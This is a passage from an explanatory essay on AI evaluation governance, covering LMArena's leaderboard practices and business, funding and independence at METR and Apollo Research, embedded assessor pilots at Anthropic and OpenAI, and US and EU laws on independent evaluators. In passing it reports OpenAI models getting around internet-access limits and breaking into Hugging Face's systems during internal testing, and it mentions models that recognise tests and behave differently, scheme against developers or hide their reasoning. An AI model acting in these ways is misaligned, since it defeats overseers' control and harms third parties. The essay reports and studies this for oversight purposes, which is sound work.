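The paper's abstract describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of up to 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't apply to its ranking. LMArena is right that nobody should expect a gain that large on its site. But training on Arena data probably helps a model in the ranking too, because Arena's team built ArenaHard to predict the ranking and the two agree closely. The MMLU scores suggest that the gain didn't extend to general knowledge.

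Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena removed models. Its official list had 47 retired models, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models almost never appeared in battles. Arena had dropped 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. The difference between proprietary and open models is modest, and some of it may be due to Arena dropping weaker models first.

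Removing models can still distort the ranking, because visitors' questions change over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left the site in 2023 would have a rating based mostly on English prompts, and that rating would still affect the ratings of the models it had met. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can change the order of a ranking. They made up the win rates, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens on the real site.

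### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to list retired models and to make clear that every lab could test several variants. It also planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, as of 30 April), marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Arena doesn't specify how many are enough or whether it discards the earlier votes, which the calculation above shows would make a difference.

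The rules also address what happened with Llama 4. A lab that wants a score before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the models differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version.

Arena has adopted fewer of the critics' main proposals:

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
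|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Arena gives the results only to the lab |
| Set a limit on variants, for example three at a time | No fixed number, only the site's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose the battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |
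| List every removed model | Adopted |

A lab can also withdraw an unreleased model mid-test, whereas Arena won't stop testing a public model once it has begun. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Volunteers may therefore do a lot of work on tests whose results they never see.

Arena has published the code that calculates its ratings and a fraction of its data, and it has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. But Singh and colleagues found that the released data leaves out private battles. Outsiders can therefore use the public data to check Arena's calculations, but not to count how many variants were tested to get a leading score.

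### From a university project to a $3 billion company

Arena began with academic sponsors and a small team that struggled to keep up with requests to add models. In April 2025, the same month Singh and colleagues' paper appeared, its founders announced they were forming a company. They had not settled on a business model, but charging labs for evaluations was already one option, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

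SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025) describes Arena's first funding round, in May, as one of the largest seed rounds in AI. The University of California's investment arm co-led the next round. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena's valuation nearly doubled between January and October.

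| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

Arena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, samples of the underlying votes and conversations, and a guaranteed delivery date. Sales reached an annual rate of $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). These figures scale up a recent period's sales to a full year, and the rate could fall quickly because customers pay for what they use and have not committed to buying more.

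Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback that labs use to improve their models. Arena says in its policy that it shares conversations from private tests to help labs improve the models they are testing. Arena therefore sells labs information that can help them rise in its ranking.

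### Whether the need for trust is enough

When Arena's founders announced the company, as LMArena, they wrote that neutrality and the community's trust would "always be essential to the success of our business". The argument has some force. Labs want a high rank because customers and journalists take the ranking seriously, and that would stop if people found out that a lab had bought its place. The labs are also rivals, so a favour to one would anger the others, who may also be Arena's customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, adds in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* that Arena has more to lose than competitors such as Surge AI, because the public ranking is its main asset.

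Sacra also makes the opposite case, warning in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* of a conflict of interest when labs that compete in the public ranking also pay for private tests. Even the appearance of bias could drive away volunteers and paying customers. Credit rating agencies, which borrowers pay to rate their debt, have long had a similar conflict.

Arena's need for trust probably keeps it from selling a rank outright. Singh and colleagues don't accuse it of changing votes or scores for anyone, and doing so would be a huge risk for a company whose value depends on its reputation. But that need gives much weaker protection against rules that help all of its large customers at once. Google has no reason to complain about unlimited private tests if it uses them too. Developers that can't afford many variants lose out, and they bring Arena less money.

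Arena's pricing makes this problem worse. Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when labs test more. Limiting labs to three variants at a time could reduce its sales, and publishing every private score could deter labs from testing at all. These two reforms would do the most to prevent selective reporting, and Arena has adopted neither. Arena had the same policy before it sold anything, so revenue can't be the original reason for it, but revenue now makes the policy harder to change.

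Arena faces little pressure from competitors either. Yupp, which The Next Web calls the only other start-up of its kind, closed in March 2026. A lab that distrusts Arena can stop buying private tests, but it can't easily find another ranking with as many voters. In his post on the dispute, Willison mentions OpenRouter's usage figures as an alternative. OpenRouter lets customers switch between models, so its figures show what people choose when they pay for the answers, though a single large customer could distort them.

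Arena has promised flexible prices for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models, and says it will rank every public model by the same method regardless of "any commercial interest". Without revealing anything about how the models work, it could make these promises easier to check by publishing how much of its revenue comes from each of the largest labs and how many private variants each lab tested before a release.

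The potential conflict now extends to safety. In October 2026, alongside its latest funding, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI models depart from human values in real use. A lab that tests 27 variants for popularity at worst inflates its rank, but if labs can privately test variants against a safety measure and release the one that scores best, the public may also think a model is safer than it is.

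## METR, an assessor that takes no money from labs but needs their access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether labs are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. For most of its history it measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to whole research projects. More recently it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether people could detect and stop them. Unlike Arena, METR takes no money from labs, but it needs models and documents that only the labs can supply.

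METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. If a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, its time horizon is two hours. METR estimated in 2025 that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in 21 months. OpenAI included the measure in its outside tests of GPT-5, Ihle borrowed the idea for WeirdML, and METR used its own estimates for Claude models in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic. A model that fails half the time can't do such work unsupervised, and METR's own study of SWE-bench solutions showed that passing an automatic test doesn't guarantee usable work. The estimates also get harder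 to make as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the best models still fail and has to time skilled people doing them. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work.

### Donations and free tokens

METR relies on donations. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, the conference organiser. Other donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

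METR also refuses gifts that employees of frontier labs make or direct. It used to be open to gifts from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because lab employees often own shares whose value could depend on what METR finds.

METR says it wants independent funding because this lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and makes its results more likely to be accurate. The freedom to choose research may matter as much as the protection against bias. A lab has an obvious reason to pay for a test of the model it is about to release, but less reason to pay for a study of how quickly the industry is approaching dangerous abilities.

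METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain. One remaining conflict is that labs give METR "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR doesn't say what the tokens are worth. For scale, 10 billion output tokens would cost $250,000 at the July 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.8.

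With enough donations, METR could pay for its own tokens instead of accepting free ones, but it would still depend on labs for access to unreleased models and to the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which labs often hide from customers. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report also drew on material that it could get only from Anthropic: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

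### Why Apollo Research charges

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers. It thinks evaluators should be paid. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, well-established industries. It generally asks its clients for a fair market rate, at least until the field finds a better way to fund the work. Its policy has four safeguards:

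- It refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation out of that evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules stop a lab from paying a bonus for a good result or giving the evaluator a separate grant to win favor, but the evaluator can still hope for another contract. An evaluator with many clients can afford to lose one, but only a handful of labs build the most advanced models.

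METR has a similar problem because it hopes labs will invite it back. Its refusal of payment also means that donors have to fund assessments that benefit labs, and METR has to compete with the labs for staff. Payment from labs could support many more evaluators than donations can, and a fixed fee probably threatens independence less than a lab's power to end the relationship does.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but in September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a large consultancy, would also evaluate its models from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

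Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which gives it some protection that a small nonprofit lacks. But it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when its customers feel confident about the technology. A pooled fund would remove the direct payment, but Accenture would still have that interest.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's assessment of AI labs shows that an evaluator can take no money from labs and still have to bargain with them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission.

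Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the lab decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

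The labs had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement for METR, which had needed approval for some reports under earlier agreements. METR sent the labs a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR therefore controlled the text, but the labs could keep much of the evidence out of it. If METR had concluded from a lab's internal figures that AI agents did most of the lab's research, for example, the lab couldn't have rewritten that analysis, but it could have had the figures redacted. METR promised to mention such a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about information they can't see.

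Until a lab approved the release of its information, it could also withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public. Readers know that four labs finished, but not whether any others started and left. If labs tend to leave when the findings look bad, published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could reduce this problem by publishing the number of labs that start each round. With so few labs, people might guess which ones had left, but taking part in a safety assessment is not a trade secret.

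METR stands by its conclusions, but it writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that its need for good relations with companies affected both the rules and the decisions it made during the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

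Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing. Avoiding comparisons between labs does the public more harm, because a legislator or a large customer would want to know which lab is most careful, and labs would have more reason to improve if they could come out badly in one. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That imbalance eased a little in September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised outsiders far more access, giving critics a standard to hold them to.

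### Working inside the lab

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has access like an employee's to a lab's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually works in the lab's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to on-site inspection in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Inspectors in those industries usually work for the state and have a legal right of entry, whereas embedded assessors have only the access the lab agrees to give.

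Outside evaluators had mostly tested models through an API shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the lab long before the public can use it. The risk depends on the lab's procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently.

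Apollo's main example is an incident during internal testing in which OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A test of the finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

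Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then committed the company in September to having embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

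Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than a paid consultancy does. Its operational independence is less clear, because Anthropic supplies its desks, computers and some of its tokens.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments at length:

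- Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
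- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire acts more as a consultant than an assessor, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be useful, but its published findings deserve less weight than an independent review of OpenAI.

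### Less access than an employee has

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, safety documents and records of past runs. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on every request for more access. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

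Apollo's six staff have four months, but they can't talk freely to everyone at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

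OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These are fair points about a first attempt, and a lab has good reasons to limit who can read its private messages. But an assessor who has to ask for each document or conversation must already know what to look for, and so loses one of the main advantages of working on site.

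The restrictions may also affect the results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. An inconclusive report could still help OpenAI's reputation if the public remembers only that an outsider found nothing.

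Charnock and colleagues recommend reversing the default, so that assessors get whatever they ask for unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse. The lab would have to share that reason with them. Assessors would have the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers.

### Rights to publish, redact and delay

None of these agreements gives a lab a general veto over the assessor's conclusions. Boero (2026) confirms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish over Anthropic's objections. The agreements differ more in what the lab can remove.

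| Assessment | Length | What the lab can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four labs, early 2026 | One month | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
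| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Continuous | Narrowly defined sensitive information |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table, because access to those models is a large part of the reason to embed anyone. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't.

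A right to remove confidential information also covers a lot, since nearly everything an assessor sees inside a lab is confidential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. For example, if Apollo found that one set of training data had taught a model to hide its reasoning, OpenAI could ask it not to describe the data. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that it had removed the evidence, but no one else could check that evidence.

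Apollo Research's most useful protection is its right to explain the limits of its own work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If an employee tells Apollo something important and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions. Transluce will similarly publish what access it requested and what OpenAI turned down. A lab can still refuse, but it can't keep the refusal private, as it could under the silent exit in METR's pilot.

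Labs also want time before publication. METR gave the four labs a week's notice in its pilot. OpenAI's protocol includes a period for responsible disclosure, which means telling a company about a flaw before telling the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI asks in its principles for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

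Delaying publication is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but the delay needs a fixed end date because models change so quickly that old findings lose much of their value. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months. If a lab could delay each one by three months, readers would always be a full report behind. A better rule would let the assessor publish its general conclusion on time and hold back only the details that an attacker could use.

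### The risk of capture

Critics argue that evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill will come to see things its way, a problem known as capture. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

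METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. If the six people at Anthropic all come from that group, they make up about a quarter of it, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI can each assign far more people to producing evidence than METR can assign to checking it.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times their current salary by the company they are assessing, and who also worries about being invited back. These pressures could affect the result even if the company pays nothing during the evaluation. The concern about job offers is realistic because METR recruits people who might otherwise work at the labs.

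Outside evaluators are also closely linked to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. He argues that many such groups grew out of the same network of donors concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. If he is right, a second evaluation by another group in that network provides less independent confirmation than it appears to.

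Defenders of these groups reply that few people understand the most advanced models, and most of those who do have worked at a lab or know people who work at one. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. Defenders also say that critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of inferring bias from friendships and old jobs.

The decisions on record so far are mixed. In November, METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development, which NPR reports prompted calls for new regulation. Apollo publicly complained about OpenAI's restrictions while its pilot was still under way. Evaluators captured by the labs would probably not have done either. But METR also admits that it held back on redactions and comparisons to keep the labs cooperating, so the pressure is real, even though METR says it didn't change the conclusions.

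METR has also said it never meant to claim that it audits labs or provides meaningful oversight of them. It could therefore reply to Gyges by partly agreeing. A small nonprofit without legal powers can give the public better information, but it can't force a lab to do anything.

Evaluators could easily bar their staff from discussing jobs with a lab during an assessment and for a period afterwards, and OpenAI's protocol already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. They could just as easily publish the market value of the free tokens each lab gives them. The threat of losing access is harder to remove. A lab could sign a multi-year contract that it can't end because of an unfavourable report, or a law could require outside audits and set minimum conditions for the evaluators.

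### The burden of proof

Other critics object to outside testing altogether because, in their view, it is based on the assumption that labs may carry on unless someone shows that a model is dangerous. Drug makers must show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. These critics think labs should have to do the same for their models, especially when experts disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe.

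They add that evaluators can't certify a model as safe, since a test can miss a danger. They say evaluations don't prevent anything unless a law requires action on the results. Worse, in their view, evaluations take money and talent that could go into campaigning for such a law, and give labs something reassuring to point to in the meantime.

One reply is that the public already carries this burden in most democracies, because a product stays legal until somebody persuades legislators to regulate it. The United States did not require drug makers to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. Defenders also argue that laws are easier to pass when evaluators already exist to carry them out. The European Union and California, among others, have passed AI laws in the past few years, which weakens the claim that no law exists to use the results.

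Evaluators can also design assessments that put more of the burden on the lab. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a lab state its safety claims first and that outsiders then try to verify or disprove them. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where one of the claims it is checking is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. If Apollo can't verify the claim, OpenAI has failed to make its case, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are similar, because Anthropic has to write the argument that METR examines.

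This answers the objection only if a failed claim has consequences. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee answer for the lab's response, and that the lab publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. They would send serious unresolved concerns to the board, and to a government body if the lab's own procedures had failed. Until a government has the power to act on such a warning, the lab can learn that its safety claim has failed and release the model anyway.

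## Laws that call for independent evaluators

Laws can take away some of a lab's freedom to limit what outside evaluators see and to ignore what they find. Illinois will require the largest labs to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and Connecticut will approve evaluators but won't require anyone to use them. A bill in Congress would make assessments compulsory and create a power to suspend dangerous models. The European Union has a voluntary code under which labs bring in outside evaluators.

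| Measure | Who qualifies | Who chooses and pays | Access owed | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent auditor with no financial interest in the lab | Lab chooses and may pay | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that a state agency designates | Lab, if it wants an assessment | None | The state's criteria, but no assessments |
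| FRONTIER Act (proposed), for the largest labs | Evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses | Lab chooses and presumably pays | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise | Lab chooses and normally pays | Adequate access, information and time | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |

### Illinois audits the lab's promises

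The Illinois law covers labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, it resembles the laws of California and New York, except that neither of those requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted audit requirements in both earlier laws but failed to keep them in.

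In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, the lab picks an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The state doesn't license auditors. The lab may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. It can require the auditor to read documents on the lab's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. In this version, even the state's attorney general gets the report with the lab's redactions.

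Each lab has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks only whether the lab has complied with the law, including its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. This may lead labs to promise less, since a lab can pass by meeting modest commitments, but if it falls slightly short of ambitious testing commitments, its deviations are listed publicly.

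### California and Connecticut approve evaluators

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants are free of control by the companies they would assess, though IVOs may charge those companies market rates. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a bill creating a state register of AI auditors.

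This law gives an IVO no right of access and does not require it to publish its assessments. Each year the IVO sends the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law instead has the agency draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies.

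Kalkar and colleagues describe a Connecticut pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Their summary doesn't cover payment, access or publication.

California and Connecticut both encourage companies to volunteer for assessment by offering some help in court. In California, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. In Connecticut, a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. These benefits also give companies a reason to look for the evaluator most likely to approve of them.

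### The federal bill asks a harder question

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Labs that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

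The proposal would fix several weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements between labs and embedded assessors. The IVO would send its report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't hold it back. The report would have to include any material limit on access. A lab that broke the access rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Officials could challenge redactions they considered too broad. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

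The IVO's standard is hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no benchmark measures that balance. An IVO might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the bill's flexibility as a strength because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date, whereas licensed specialists can change their methods. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But flexibility also means two IVOs could assess the same lab and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

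### The European code

Labs can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the code requires independent assessment in some situations. A lab is exempt if its model is no riskier than a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched early for outside evaluators and found none who were qualified. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives labs a reason not to search hard.

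The code is more specific than the American measures about test quality. Its third appendix requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test was sound), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

### What a benchmark can't do for a regulator

A regulator could avoid many of these arrangements by setting a score limit on a respected benchmark, but errors in the benchmark could make the rule ineffective. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 60% on the original version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, even a model that solved every problem correctly would not have triggered the rule, because errors in the answer key would have limited its score to about 57%.

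A regulator needs evidence that an evaluation method works before giving it legal force. The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, sets out the basic steps. Evaluators should define the ability they want to measure, explain why the chosen test measures it, check automatic marking against human judgement on a sample, and keep complete logs. Laws about catastrophic risk depend mostly on tests of safeguards, of agents, of a model's tendencies, and of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The guidance doesn't cover these tests, although it refers readers elsewhere for some of them.

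Even a sound result applies only to what the evaluator tested. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to specify the version of the system, its tools and safeguards, and its permitted uses. A model might need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They also cite a tracker in which leading labs average about two months between releases. At that pace, a lab would release about six models between one Illinois audit and the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings list their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

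The same paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much they can learn from an audit. The first matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading labs, requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the fourth. A legislature that requires audits now will get one of the first two levels, and the published reports should specify which.

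Competent staff are hard to identify because nobody yet certifies AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where examiners take proficiency tests, sometimes hidden in their ordinary work. For AI, a licensing body could give evaluators a model with a planted fault and check who finds it.

Rules on conflicts of interest are more developed. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access, time and independence. Staff of METR and Transluce helped write it. Under AEF-1, people who hold shares directly in a lab, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of its evaluation. The engrossed Illinois text is weaker. It bars a financial interest between the lab and the audit firm, but for individual staff it only requires the report to disclose conflicts, so an auditor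 whose spouse owned shares in the lab could apparently still take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction.

A lab may believe that a finding is wrong, and an evaluator may believe that the lab is hiding a relevant document, so both need somewhere to take a dispute. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about access to a neutral arbitrator and contested findings to a panel of other independent verification organizations. They borrow part of this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets a platform propose alternative data when it objects to a researcher's request. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a lab couldn't pass by withholding evidence.

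The FRONTIER Act gives a lab 14 days to say how it will respond to an IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to judge the response. Neither the bill's section on IVOs nor the Illinois audit provisions create an independent referee for disputed findings.

### When the lab pays an evaluator it chose

The American measures that set payment terms allow a lab to hire its own evaluator, which is the simplest way to pay for an evaluation. Credit ratings worked the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid government-designated agencies to rate them. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so strict agencies lost business. Agencies gave top ratings to securities that contained risky subprime mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their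 value and the agencies downgraded them.

The bans on result-based fees in Illinois and California wouldn't have prevented this, because an agency paid a flat fee could still hope for the bank's next deal. Government approval didn't help either, and may have made investors less careful.

AI evaluators are in some ways in a worse position than the rating agencies were, because there are so few leading labs to hire them. For now, labs can't easily shop around for a favorable evaluator because there are also few evaluators, but that will get easier if licensing succeeds in bringing more firms into the market.

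A second difference is that bad ratings eventually show up in defaults because there are many loans to count, while catastrophes are so rare that a lax evaluator can look good for years. Suppose a strict IVO and a lax one each cover five labs for five years, and each lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under the strict IVO and 2% under the lax one. The lax IVO would still have a 60% chance of seeing no catastrophes, compared with 78% for the strict one. The public couldn't tell them apart by results, so somebody has to inspect their work.

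### What the audit levy pays for

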